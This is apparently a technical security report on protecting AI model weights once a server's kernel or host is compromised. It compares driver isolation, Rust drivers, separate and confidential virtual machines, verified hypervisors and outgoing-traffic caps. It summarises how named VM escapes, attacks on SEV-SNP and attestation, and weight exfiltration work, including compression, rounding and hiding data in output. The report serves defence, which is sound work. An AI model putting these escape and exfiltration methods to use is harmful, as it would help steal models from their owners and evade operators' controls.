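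Suppose the operator has a 0.3 chance of noticing an intrusion before the attacker controls the kernel and, failing that, a 0.5 chance of noticing it afterwards if the server's logs remain accurate. The overall chance of discovery is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. If the attacker falsifies the logs and equipment outside the server has only a 0.1 chance of detecting the intrusion, the overall chance drops to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. Thirty of those 37 percentage points come from the period before the attacker controls the kernel, so a reliable exploit that leaves few traces is particularly useful to an intruder.

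An attacker who can only read kernel memory can't falsify the logs, but may not need to, because Linux doesn't normally record the kernel's reads of its own memory. The logs may be accurate and still contain no sign that data was stolen.

The operator may still notice the copy leaving the network. RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Limits on outgoing traffic would slow the transfer. Without them, the operator has about two hours to notice it and cut the connection.

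## Can a GPU driver run without full kernel privileges?

A flaw in a GPU driver can give an attacker control of the kernel because part of the driver runs with the kernel's privileges. If that part ran as an ordinary process, an attacker who exploited it would at first control only that process. Zircon and Genode, two less common operating-system projects, run GPU drivers this way, but Linux, Windows and macOS do not.

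### Why GPU drivers are in the kernel

A GPU driver in the broad sense has a user-space part, such as the CUDA libraries, and a kernel part. The user-space part prepares instructions for the GPU and needs GPU memory to hold them. Collabora's *Building Tyr in Rust part 3 managing GPU memory* (2026) explains that the kernel part allocates this memory.

Speed is the traditional reason for keeping the second part in the kernel. Kernel code can call a driver in the kernel directly, as it would any other function. To reach a driver in another process, it has to pass a message and switch the processor to that process. Early versions of Windows NT ran graphics drivers outside the kernel, and a single system call could require six changes of processor mode. This hurt performance, so Microsoft moved the drivers into the kernel in version 4. According to Metzger and colleagues, people have widely believed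 ever since that GPU drivers are too performance-critical to run entirely outside the kernel.

The driver also has to respond to interrupts, the signals a GPU sends when it finishes a job or runs into a fault. The kernel can respond immediately, whereas waking a process takes longer.

The main security problem is the driver's control of the GPU's page tables. Moving the driver out of the kernel would achieve little if it kept that control, because it could still reach other processes' memory. An IOMMU could limit which memory the GPU can reach, but some systems lack one, and on others a hypervisor controls it.

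### The Cambridge study

Metzger and colleagues, most of whose paper is about solving these problems, worked with Panfrost, a driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. They moved most of it into an ordinary process, which handles a job as follows:

1. A program's graphics library makes an ioctl call. A small piece of added code intercepts the call and sends it to the driver process as a message.
2. The driver process prepares the job and asks the kernel to schedule it.
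3. The GPU runs the job and sends an interrupt. A short handler in the kernel acknowledges it, records what kind of interrupt it was, and wakes the driver process to do the rest.

The handler runs in a sandbox based on BPF, the Linux feature for running small supplied programs in the kernel. The researchers' version is more restricted than the one in Linux, and a handler can reach only the GPU's control registers. Programs still access mapped GPU memory directly, so model weights would not have to pass through the messages.

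A separate kernel component controls the GPU's page tables. The researchers propose that GPU companies write this component and operating-system vendors check it. Only two of its functions can add page-table entries, and only for memory that the kernel has set aside for the GPU. The driver process also cannot access the registers that specify where the GPU's page tables are.

The researchers compared this design with the original kernel driver on 14 compute programs and 38 graphics tests. They also tested a variant that uses CHERI, the processor design in which software cannot forge pointers.

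| Increase in running time | Ordinary process | CHERI variant |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, average | 7.9% | 6% |
| Compute, worst case | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Graphics, average | 5.5% | 5% |
| Graphics, worst case | 12.6% | 11.2% |

The slowdown depends mainly on how often a program gives the GPU a new job. If a program submits s jobs in its original running time t, and the new design adds a delay c to each submission, the slowdown is roughly

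s × c / t.

If c is 50 microseconds, a program that submits 100 jobs a second would slow down by 0.5%, and one that submits 1,000 would slow down by 5%. A program can hide much of this delay by submitting its next job while the GPU is working on the last one. The two compute programs with slowdowns above 20% did not do this. All the others slowed down by less than 9%.

In this case, moving the driver out of the kernel replaced 3,209 lines of kernel code with 4,511. The new design left 822 lines of page-table code in the kernel and added 3,689 lines for the interrupt sandbox and a general framework. But other GPU drivers could share the added code, and it would be very small compared with a driver of roughly a million lines, like NVIDIA's.

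### What CHERI adds

A CHERI pointer takes up 128 bits, twice the usual size. The extra space holds its bounds and permissions, which software can narrow but never widen. The hardware also keeps a hidden tag for each pointer. If a program tampers with the pointer, the hardware clears the tag and the pointer becomes unusable.

The driver and the programs that use it can safely share one set of page tables because the pointers themselves limit what each process can reach. They can then pass each other a pointer instead of copying a message, and the processor can switch between them with less overhead. This explains the lower averages in the table.

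These averages omit some of the overhead of adopting CHERI because the original driver in the comparison also ran on it. The researchers expect CHERI to add 2–3% to running time on a production processor. Sharing page tables could also let one process influence the instructions another executes speculatively, before the processor knows whether it needs them. The researchers designed a new processor register to prevent this, but they could only simulate its overhead because they could not change the chip.

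The software they used also lacked CHERI's protection against use-after-free flaws. CHERI can provide this by finding and disabling old pointers to released memory, but the version of the operating system that let processes share page tables did not support it.

CHERI is unlikely to reach AI servers soon. According to the Linux news site LWN, existing programs still run on a CHERI processor but do not get its protections. The researchers had to recompile programs for CHERI. For some graphics tests, they replayed recordings because the necessary libraries had no CHERI versions. The GPU in their tests also did not enforce CHERI's rules. Naylor, Joannou and colleagues have since worked on building the same protection into GPUs (*CHERI-SIMT*).

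### What could an attacker still do?

An attacker who exploited a flaw in the driver process on a server that runs other customers' models would need a second flaw to change process credentials, read the page cache or access the memory of unrelated programs. The kernel's logs would also stay reliable. Metzger and colleagues suggest restricting the process further with tools such as seccomp.

An attacker who took over the driver process could probably still read the weights in GPU memory. The process serves every program that uses the GPU and holds an open file from each, through which it can request access to GPU memory from the kernel. It also selects which jobs to submit. The attacker could probably map another program's GPU memory or submit a job that copies it. Metzger and colleagues aimed only to stop attackers from gaining kernel privileges and did not test such an attack.

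A separate driver process for each customer could reduce this risk if the kernel kept each customer's GPU memory separate. The researchers leave this design for future work, partly because the processes would have to coordinate their use of the hardware.

The design mainly protects the copies of model weights in main memory and on disk, and does much less to protect the copy in GPU memory, which lasts longest.

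### Would the results hold for a data-centre GPU?

The test GPU, a Mali G76, is a mobile design that shares main memory with the processor. The researchers also used only one processor core, because their driver, unlike the original, would otherwise have benefited from running several threads.

The slowdown could be smaller on a data-centre GPU. The Mali G76 relies on the kernel to schedule jobs, so the new driver had to make an extra round trip for each one. Some newer GPUs schedule jobs in firmware, so a program or driver process can submit them directly. CUDA programs generally do this already, through queues in memory the driver has mapped for them. When programs submit jobs directly, moving the driver would mostly slow down setup, such as loading a model, and have little effect once the model is running.

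The security benefit could be smaller too, because NVIDIA's memory management is more complicated. Much of the nvidia-uvm module, which updates page tables as it moves data, might have to stay in the kernel as part of the trusted component. The first of the two flaws Quarkslab found was in this module. The design would also have to handle servers in which several GPUs and network cards access each other's memory.

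Metzger and colleagues expect their approach to work for larger drivers because they have the same main parts as Panfrost. That is plausible, but only a test on a data-centre GPU could measure the overhead. Google's TPUs, which are AI chips, already work with much of their driver code outside the kernel.

### Rewriting the driver in Rust

A driver written in a memory-safe language such as Rust still has full kernel privileges but should contain fewer flaws that an attacker can use. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use the memory after its release. It also rejects code in which two threads could change the same data without coordination. When the program runs, checks stop it from reaching outside an array and overwriting other data. In the kernel, a failed check may crash the machine, but that is better than letting an attacker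 take it over.

Writing a GPU driver in Rust probably doesn't make it much slower. *Racing karts on a Rust GPU kernel driver* (Almeida, 2025) reports that a prototype of Tyr, a Rust driver for newer Mali GPUs, ran full-screen 3D games as fast as the equivalent C driver.

These guarantees do not cover everything a driver does. A driver must control hardware and call kernel code written in C, and programmers mark such operations "unsafe" because the compiler cannot fully check them. The compiler would also accept a mistake in the driver's logic, such as CVE-2023-4272, a flaw in Arm's Mali driver. That driver did not properly clear old data from the processor's cache. *An interesting cache coherence vulnerability in the Mali GPU driver* (u1f383, 2025) explains that an attacker could then read whatever earlier programs had left in main memory, which on a server might include model weights.

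Rust also does not stop a driver from freeing a page of memory that the GPU can still access, because it checks the driver's own pointers but not what the GPU does. Hardware protection can fail in similar low-level code too. GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* describes how a researcher used a Mali driver flaw to run code in the kernel despite Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which is meant to make memory corruption almost impossible to exploit.

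Rust would probably have prevented the use-after-free that Quarkslab exploited and the double free that Palmiotti and Lovejoy found. Its bounds checks might also have stopped Lin and colleagues from taking over the kernel, but by then they already had the model's weights from GPU memory. Rust doesn't protect against a backdoor in the driver, whereas the Cambridge design would confine most backdoors to the driver process.

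### How far along is Nova?

Nova, the Linux source tree's Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs, began as a Red Hat project in 2024, and NVIDIA's engineers now work on it too. According to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*, John Hubbard of NVIDIA and Danilo Krummrich of Red Hat said at a conference in October 2026 that Nova should eventually replace NVIDIA's open kernel modules. The abstract of their talk, *Nova* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026), adds that Rust's types help enforce the boundaries between the driver's components.

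Nova was not ready to run AI models in late 2026. It could start the firmware on NVIDIA GPUs from Turing to Blackwell and had some basic functions, but CUDA support was still future work. A set of patches for managing GPU memory was in its twelfth version in April (Fernandes, 2026, *gpu*). Part of the support for dividing a GPU between virtual machines is due in Linux 7.5, and the rest no earlier than 7.6 (Maldonado, 2026, *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova*).

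Rust code also needs hardening. In June, Danilo Krummrich (2026) submitted changes for Linux 7.2 that added size and position checks to the code for reading the card's firmware tables. Without these checks, damaged or malicious data might not corrupt memory, but it could still make the driver fail or use the wrong values.

### Moving work to the card's firmware

Nova relies on the GSP, a small processor on NVIDIA's cards, to do much of the work of a traditional driver. Tux Machines' *Linux Graphics* (2024) reports that when Red Hat announced the project, it expected this to make Nova much simpler than Nouveau, the older community driver.

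Moving code from the kernel to the card does not remove its flaws. Firmware can contain the same classes of flaw as a kernel driver, and a malicious program may still reach the faulty code if the kernel forwards the program's commands to the GSP. An attacker who took over the GSP this way would not yet control the kernel, but might be able to read the weights anyway.

Firmware is also harder for outsiders to examine and repair. Because the GSP firmware is closed and signed, an operator cannot fix a flaw or remove an unused function. Security software running on the server's main processor may not notice an attack inside the GSP.

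The table compares what happens to each class of flaw under the three approaches.

| Flaw | Driver in a separate process | Kernel driver in Rust | Work moved to firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | Gives control of the driver process | Mostly prevented, except in unsafe code or when the GPU keeps access to a released page | Can give control of the GSP |
| Out-of-bounds write | Gives control of the driver process | Mostly prevented, but may crash the kernel | Can give control of the GSP |
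| Race condition | Affects the driver process | Uncoordinated changes to data prevented; other timing mistakes remain | Affects the GSP |
| Logic error | Affects the driver process | Remains in the kernel | Affects the GSP |
| Mistake in GPU page tables | Remains in the kernel component | Remains in the kernel unless it is a memory error | Moves only if the firmware manages the tables |

The approaches could be combined, with a small Rust component managing the page tables while the rest of the driver runs in a separate process. An attacker who took over the process or the firmware might still get the weights from GPU memory, but would need another flaw to control the kernel.

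### Obstacles to adoption

GPU companies compete on small differences in speed, so they have little reason to accept a slower driver. With a 7.9% slowdown, an operator with 1,000 GPUs would need about 79 more to do the same work in the same time. A customer who runs only trusted programs on each server might consider that a poor use of money.

The interfaces around the driver also change often. Nova's source contains definitions for firmware release 570.144, and its developers may have to revise them when NVIDIA changes the firmware. They are building the kernel's Rust support at the same time as the driver. For Linux 7.2, a change in how Rust drivers hold on to hardware resources required revisions to both Nova and Tyr.

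However, Nova cannot run existing CUDA programs because it is incompatible with the interface that NVIDIA's user-space libraries use today. Adapting those libraries depends largely on NVIDIA, since CUDA is closed-source.

A driver in a separate process would also need NVIDIA's help, because its designers have to know which hardware registers are safe to expose. Metzger and colleagues had no official documentation for their Mali GPU and relied on a list of register names from reverse engineering. They point out that early NVIDIA GPUs had several indirect ways to reach registers and video memory, so blocking direct access might not be enough. Without CHERI, the processor can only grant access to whole pages. If a safe register shares a page with a dangerous one, the driver process has to go through the kernel to use the safe one.

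Outsiders can replace only part of NVIDIA's software. nvdriver, an unofficial driver that appeared in December 2026, is written in Rust but still needs NVIDIA's firmware and user-space libraries, according to Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*. Cybernews' *Developer reverse-engineers Nvidia driver, unlocks more performance by removing artificial software locks* reports that the driver has many bugs and has had little testing beyond one generation of GPUs. nvdriver also works alongside NVIDIA's existing nvidia-uvm module, so a server using it would still run some of NVIDIA's C code with full kernel privileges.

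## What still protects the weights after the kernel has fallen?

Today's AI servers run their GPU drivers with full kernel privileges, so an operator should plan for an attacker who takes over a kernel. A server that runs virtual machines has several kernels, one on the host and one in each virtual machine, or guest. Whether a protection survives may depend on which kernel the attacker controls.

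| Protection | Attacker controls the kernel of a guest without the weights | Attacker controls the host's kernel | Attacker controls the kernel of the guest that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate virtual machines | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Confidential virtual machine with a GPU | Holds | Designed to hold | Fails |
| Small verified layer beneath the host's kernel | Holds | Holds for main memory, under the proof's assumptions | Fails |
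| Cap on traffic, enforced outside the server | Slows the theft | Slows the theft | Slows the theft |

### Giving a GPU to a virtual machine

With GPU passthrough, the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one guest, and the IOMMU limits the card to that guest's memory. The guest runs NVIDIA's driver, and the host doesn't need it. An attacker who exploited a driver flaw of the kind Quarkslab found would gain control of the guest's kernel, not the host's.

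That protects the host and the other guests, but usually not the weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a typical deployment of NVIDIA's confidential computing, the guest with the GPU also holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the card. Ordinary passthrough has the same layout. If that guest also runs untrusted code, such as programs written by an AI agent, one flaw in the guest's kernel or GPU driver is enough to expose the weights. An operator can avoid this by running the untrusted code in a separate guest.

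| | One guest | Two guests |
|---|---|---|
| First guest | Weights, serving software, GPU driver and untrusted code | Weights, serving software and GPU driver |
| Second guest | None | Untrusted code with its own kernel and no GPU |
| Host | Kernel and hypervisor | Kernel and hypervisor |
| What the untrusted code needs to reach the weights | A flaw in the guest's kernel or GPU driver | A flaw in the host or in the serving software |

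The cloud company Vercel runs each customer's code in a separate guest. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the code runs in a container inside the guest, but Vercel does not count the container as a security boundary. It assumes that the customer may control the guest's entire kernel.

An operator can give untrusted code that needs a GPU its own card. If the operator instead divides one card between guests with NVIDIA's GPU-sharing software, the host is again running NVIDIA's code. The use-after-free vulnerability CVE-2026-24187 affected both that software and the ordinary drivers.

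Neither layout protects the weights from the host. The host's kernel can read a guest's main memory, and Gu and colleagues note that host administrators can normally also read and change the memory of a GPU that a guest is using.

### PwnEscape

In October 2026 Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai published a way to escape from a guest to its host. The flaw, CVE-2026-99999 or PwnEscape, is in the Linux kernel's networking code. A guest can let the host finish calculating a packet's checksum, a number that helps the recipient detect transmission errors. The host's kernel didn't check the guest's instructions for this carefully enough, so it could read and write memory outside the packet.

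Yibelo found the flaw in a Vercel contest that offered up to $1 million for breaking out of the company's sandboxes. On Vercel's production servers, each packet could carry out about 32 bytes of the host's memory, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). A terabyte would take about 31 billion packets, or 3.6 days at 100,000 packets a second. The leaked bytes also come from whatever lies next to the packet, so this would be a poor way to copy a large model. The flaw is more dangerous for encryption keys, since a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long. Vercel said no contestant had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data.

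Yibelo then gained root on the host in a test on his own machines. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* points out that this test was easier than a real attack. The guest ran under Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program for small virtual machines, but without Firecracker's jailer, which restricts what an attacker can do after taking over the Firecracker process. Production systems are supposed to use the jailer. However, the exploit could read the host's memory before it took over that process, so the jailer might not have protected weights in main memory. The jailer also had a flaw in January that allowed an attacker to overwrite files on the host, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026).

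Gerke dates the faulty code to 2008 in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that finding the flaw took three days and less than $700 in AI model fees. The fix entered the main kernel source on 14 October, but Ubuntu and SUSE were still preparing updates at the end of the month. Customers could do nothing from inside their guests, because only the operator can replace the host's kernel. Among hosting companies, Netcup began restarting its servers and Hetzner installed a temporary filter. Amazon said its main cloud computing services were not affected.

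### Are hypervisor flaws rarer than kernel flaws?

On most Linux servers, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. A program such as QEMU or Firecracker runs alongside it and imitates disks, network cards and other devices for the guest. A flaw in KVM, in this program or in other host code that handles the guest's data can let an attacker escape from the guest. The table lists seven such flaws from 2026.

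| Flaw | Public | Faulty code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747 | April | Firecracker | Possible code execution on the host, according to Amazon |
| QEMU and UTM escape | April | QEMU | Working escape on macOS |
| ITScape | June | KVM on Arm processors | Commands with root privileges on the host |
| Januscape | July | KVM on Intel and AMD | Host crash; reports of a full exploit |
| Zapscape | After mid-July | KVM on Intel and AMD | Commands with root privileges on the host |
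| PwnEscape | October | Linux networking code | Root on a test host |
| CVE-2026-99312 | November | KVM on AMD | About 127 GB of a cloud host's memory read |

AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) and Ryan A.'s *QEMU and UTM Escape* (2026) describe the two flaws outside the Linux kernel. Ryan A. worked with AI models. Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Dirty Frag, also found the flaws in *ITScape* and *Zapscape*, and a third whose name ends in "scape" but doesn't begin with "Pwn". He believes that his *ITScape* exploit was the first public one of its kind for KVM on Arm. *Zapscape* describes a use-after-free in KVM's memory management.

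Januscape and CVE-2026-99312 both require nested virtualization, which lets a guest run virtual machines of its own. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains this feature makes KVM use old memory-management code that most guests never reach. Zapscape is in the same code, so it probably needs the feature too. A model server has no use for nested virtualization, but current kernels turn it on by default, according to VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*. Ubuntu says guests on clouds that do not allow nested virtualization are not exposed to Januscape.

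CVE-2026-99312, a use-after-free in the part of KVM that confines each guest, shows how much one escape can expose. Terra Security's researchers used it to read memory on DigitalOcean's host that could have included other customers' virtual machines, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). On their own server, they also changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. Stable kernels with a fix came out 27 days after the maintainers learned of the flaw. Red Hat's preliminary assessment nevertheless treated the flaw as able only to disrupt service and rated its severity 5.6 out of 10, while the kernel project rated it 8.8.

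Public escapes appear to be less common than ordinary privilege escalations. Of the 16 flaws in the earlier hardening table, 14 have nothing to do with virtual machines, and Antipov counted root exploits for 18 patched Linux flaws, some of which may also be in the table. That is between two and five times as many as the seven escapes. Neither list is complete, though, and researchers may spend less time on hypervisors.

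On an Intel or AMD server without nested virtualization, PwnEscape would remain, along with a flaw in whichever device program the operator uses. If that makes two usable escapes a year and each stays open for 14 days, the earlier model gives an exposure of about 7%, compared with 27% for the hardened server whose untrusted code shared a kernel with the GPU driver. If the operator takes 30 days because updating the host interrupts every guest, exposure rises to 15%. Separate guests are therefore worth having, but anyone who takes over the host can still read the weights.

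### Excluding the host's kernel

A confidential virtual machine is meant to keep its memory secret even from the host. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host's kernel never has, and hardware checks stop the host from altering the memory unnoticed. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended the protection to its GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation. An attacker who used PwnEscape or CVE-2026-99312 to read such a guest's memory should get only encrypted data.

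The guest's owner also needs evidence that the protection is real, because a malicious host could offer an ordinary virtual machine or a fake GPU. This evidence comes from attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on its own identity and on the software it has loaded. On a server with an H100, the weights reach the GPU as follows:

1. The processor starts the guest in encrypted memory and measures its software, which means calculating a short fingerprint of it.
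2. NVIDIA's driver inside the guest and the GPU's own small processor agree on a secret. From this they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. A verifier checks the GPU's signed report. The signature leads back through a chain of certificates to NVIDIA and depends on a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip. The verifier asks NVIDIA whether it has withdrawn any of the certificates, then compares up to 64 measurements of the card's firmware and settings with approved values.
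4. A key server outside the machine checks the reports from the processor and the GPU. If both are acceptable, it sends the guest the key for the encrypted weights files.
5. The guest decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again for the GPU, and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the host can read. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

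The owner chooses the key server in step 4; it is not part of the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential containers on many machines, combines the processor's and GPU's evidence into one report so that a single service can check both.

Gu and colleagues tested the GPU part by reading, from the host, all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in an H100's main block of control registers. About 8% returned a non-zero value in normal mode, but only 1,042 (0.02%) did in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 positions are for.

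They also examined six routes by which data travel between the guest and the card. The contents of the driver's commands were encrypted, but much of the surrounding information, such as a command's place in the queue, was readable. Someone controlling the host could learn when the driver sent commands and perhaps make the card repeat or skip some. Larger transfers took measurably longer, so their timing could reveal their size. None of these leaks contains the weights. However, the weights travel through NVIDIA's closed CUDA libraries, the one route whose protection the researchers could not check, so their account of step 5 is inferred from the rest of the design.

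Their server supported confidential mode with only one GPU at a time. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, which makes confidential computing more relevant to the largest models.

### What a confidential virtual machine still trusts

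The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a protection to hold. Confidential computing removes the host from that base but leaves a lot of software in it.

| Component | Trusted with an ordinary guest | Trusted with a confidential guest and GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Host's kernel and hypervisor | Yes | No |
| Host's start-up firmware (BIOS) | Yes | No, by design |
| Processor and its security firmware | Yes | Yes |
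| GPU and its firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Guest's kernel and GPU driver | Yes | Yes |
| Serving software | Yes | Yes |

The guest's kernel and the GPU driver must still be trusted because they handle the plaintext and the keys. Gu and colleagues write that any compromise of the guest effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. An attacker who takes over the serving software and exploits a driver flaw inside the guest can read the weights as easily as on an ordinary server. Confidential computing therefore complements separate guests, since it protects against a compromised host while they keep untrusted code away from the driver.

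Attestation does not detect such an attack. The processor measures the software when the guest starts, and a kernel with an undiscovered flaw passes the check. If an attacker exploits the flaw a week later, the original measurement is still correct.

Confidential computing also adds code to the host. One of the serious flaws that Alsawaf's AI review picked out in July affected hosts that run untrusted guests with SEV-SNP. A flaw like that might give an attacker control of the host without exposing a confidential guest's weights.

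### Attacks on confidential virtual machines

Researchers have repeatedly found ways for a malicious host to get around these protections. Two attacks on SEV-SNP became public in September 2026.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) redirects the processor's internal data traffic while the machine starts. AMD's security processor then sends the data for the table that protects guests' memory to a device under the attacker's control, without detecting the error. The real table is never set up, so the hypervisor can read and change a confidential guest's memory. It can also forge attestation reports. This also undermines step 4 above, because a key server that accepted a forged report would send the key for the weights to the attacker.

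The other attack, *SKYFALL*, exploits a shortcut that AMD processors use to find recently used data. By making the processor confuse two addresses, privileged software on the host can recover fragments of a protected guest's data from inside the chip. As with PwnEscape, small fragments may be enough if they contain a key.

Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and that Mior also requires control of the BIOS. The researchers demonstrated them in laboratories on AMD's EPYC server processors. An intruder who had escaped from a guest into the host's kernel would meet Skyfall's main precondition, but would still need a way to change the BIOS to use Mior. Intel's TDX has had flaws too, and Gu and colleagues list several each for AMD and Intel. Physical attacks such as DDRop, described in SC Media's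 *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, require brief access to the server's memory modules.

A weakness in the connection to an attested machine can also undermine attestation. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and other researchers studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted network connection. They found that an attacker could pass on a genuine machine's attestation evidence while the client encrypted its data for a different, compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. If a key server used such a connection, it might approve the genuine machine but send the key to the compromised one.

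SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Meta's Private Processing among the affected systems. WhatsApp uses Private Processing to offer AI features such as message summaries while keeping users' messages secret from Meta. A model's owner would use the same isolation from the host to keep weights secret from an intruder or a cloud provider, but there is no public evidence that any leading developer relies on it to protect the weights of all its most valuable models.

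Despite these attacks, a confidential guest makes a host compromise much less useful. An attacker who controls the host can read the weights in an ordinary guest, but needs a second flaw to read them in a confidential one, whether in the processor, the GPU's protection or the software inside the guest. Operators have to install firmware updates as promptly as kernel updates to keep that advantage.

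### Can anyone prove that an isolation layer works?

If an isolation layer is small enough, researchers can formally verify it, which gives a stronger guarantee than testing. They write a mathematical specification of what the code should do and use a computer to check a proof that the code meets it. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel that leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary processes.

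Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the first proof for seL4 in 2009. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and covered about 8,700 lines of C. If the proof's assumptions hold, that code cannot contain an out-of-bounds write or a use-after-free. Later proofs showed that seL4 stops a process from reading or changing memory it has no permission to use.

The original proof assumed that the hardware behaves as documented and that the compiler, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code are correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The proofs also assume that devices cannot write directly to memory, or that trusted drivers or an IOMMU control them. This condition is hard to meet on a GPU server, where devices constantly read and write main memory. The proofs do not cover attacks such as SKYFALL, which exploit how a processor works internally.

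In 2021 Shih-Wei Li and colleagues at Columbia University applied the same approach to KVM in SeKVM, a version for Arm processors. They moved control of the memory page tables into a core of a few thousand lines and proved that this core keeps guests' data secret and unaltered. The rest of the host's kernel, including its networking code, cannot read a guest's memory. An attacker who used a flaw like PwnEscape against such a host would control most of its software but would still have to break the core. The guest has to encrypt its own disk and network data, because these pass through the untrusted part of the host.

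Google's pKVM divides Android's hypervisor in a similar way. In 2025 it received a certificate at the highest level of SESIP, an international security evaluation scheme, after an independent laboratory examined it and tried to break it. The certificate is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out every flaw the way a proof can within its assumptions.

Nobody has published a comparable proof for a GPU driver that can run large AI models, partly because such drivers are so large. The seL4 proof took about 11 person-years, excluding the development of general tools, or roughly 1.3 person-years per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a driver of a million lines would take about 1,300 person-years. AI tools may reduce the work considerably, but a proof also needs an exact description of what the hardware does, which NVIDIA does not publish for its GPUs. Much of the driver's work also takes place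 in closed firmware, and the proof would need revising whenever NVIDIA changed the code.

A verified layer can still confine an unverified driver. If the driver runs in its own guest and the layer controls the IOMMU, an attacker who takes over the driver cannot reach other guests' memory. But the attacker could probably still read the weights in GPU memory, as in Metzger and colleagues' design.

### Slowing the copy down

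An attacker who can read the weights still has to get them out of the server. A cap on outgoing traffic can delay this if equipment outside the server enforces it.

Copying S bytes over a connection that carries r bits a second takes

8S / r seconds.

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s. The table shows how long copying takes if the attacker compresses the weights or chooses a smaller target. It assumes that lossless compression reduces their size by 30%.

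| What the attacker copies | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 TB | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Full weights with lossless compression | 700 GB | 16 hours | 65 days |
| The same weights rounded from 16 bits to 4 | 250 GB | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| A model with 70 billion parameters, at 4 bits | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 3.2 days |
| A small set of changes to a public model | 200 MB | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |

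Rounding the weights usually makes the model somewhat worse, but a thief may accept that to finish in a quarter of the time. The last row applies to companies that adapt a public model for their own use. An attacker can download the public model and needs to steal only the changes, so a traffic cap gives these companies almost no protection. A cap also gives almost no protection to encryption keys, passwords and short pieces of secret code.

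A delay is useful only if the operator notices the theft before the copy is complete. Suppose the operator has a 2% chance of discovering the intrusion each day. Over 93 days, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.98⁹³, or about 85%. If the attacker rounds the weights to 4 bits and finishes in 23 days, the chance falls to 37%. At 100 Mbit/s, the full copy takes less than a day and the chance is about 2%. The cap therefore needs to be strict, and the operator needs a way to detect intruders that doesn't depend on the compromised kernel.

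A limit of 1 Mbit/s can be enough for a server running a language model, because the model's answers are small. If a server produces 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second and each takes up four bytes, its output is 0.16 Mbit/s. But many services send each token in a separate message as soon as it is ready. If every message takes up 300 bytes, the traffic rises to 12 Mbit/s, and at that rate a terabyte could be sent in under eight days. To avoid this, an operator could let the server send plain text to a gateway, which would then create the larger messages for customers. Models that produce images or video need a much higher limit.

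An attacker might hide pieces of the weights in what looks like ordinary output. A filter that looks for suspicious files might miss them, but a cap on the total volume of outgoing data still limits how much the attacker can send. The cap has to cover every way out, including backups, remote administration and links to other servers. It should also apply to the whole site, since an attacker who controls 20 servers capped at 1 Mbit/s each can send a terabyte in under five days.

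Where the operator enforces the cap determines which kernel compromises it can survive. Vercel applies its network restrictions on the host, so customers who control a guest's kernel cannot switch them off, but an attacker who escaped to the host could. A cap enforced on a separate gateway survives a host compromise too, but if the gateway runs Linux, it may have the same flaws as the server. The TCP flaw CVE-2026-98432, for example, could give an attacker root access over the network. A device that only forwards and counts data can run far less code than an AI server and needs no GPU driver, so it is a more realistic candidate for formal verification.

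### Limiting where the weights can be read

A key server can reduce the number of machines that hold plaintext weights. If it releases the decryption key only to machines running approved software, an attacker who copies the stored files or takes over an unapproved machine cannot decrypt the weights. The operator can also withdraw approval from old kernels and drivers when a fix comes out. Servers without the update then cannot load the weights the next time they start, so forgotten machines do not stay vulnerable for months.

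The key server can't take back a key it has already released. A machine that was running when the operator withdrew approval still has the weights in memory, so the operator has to restart it. If an attacker took over its kernel before then, changing the rules on the key server comes too late to protect the weights.

When a model is split across several servers, each machine holds only part of the weights, so an attacker who compromises one gets only that part. The largest models often have to be split anyway, since a server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory and cannot hold a terabyte of weights. An attacker who gets half the layers can't run the model, although the stolen half might make it cheaper to train a replacement.

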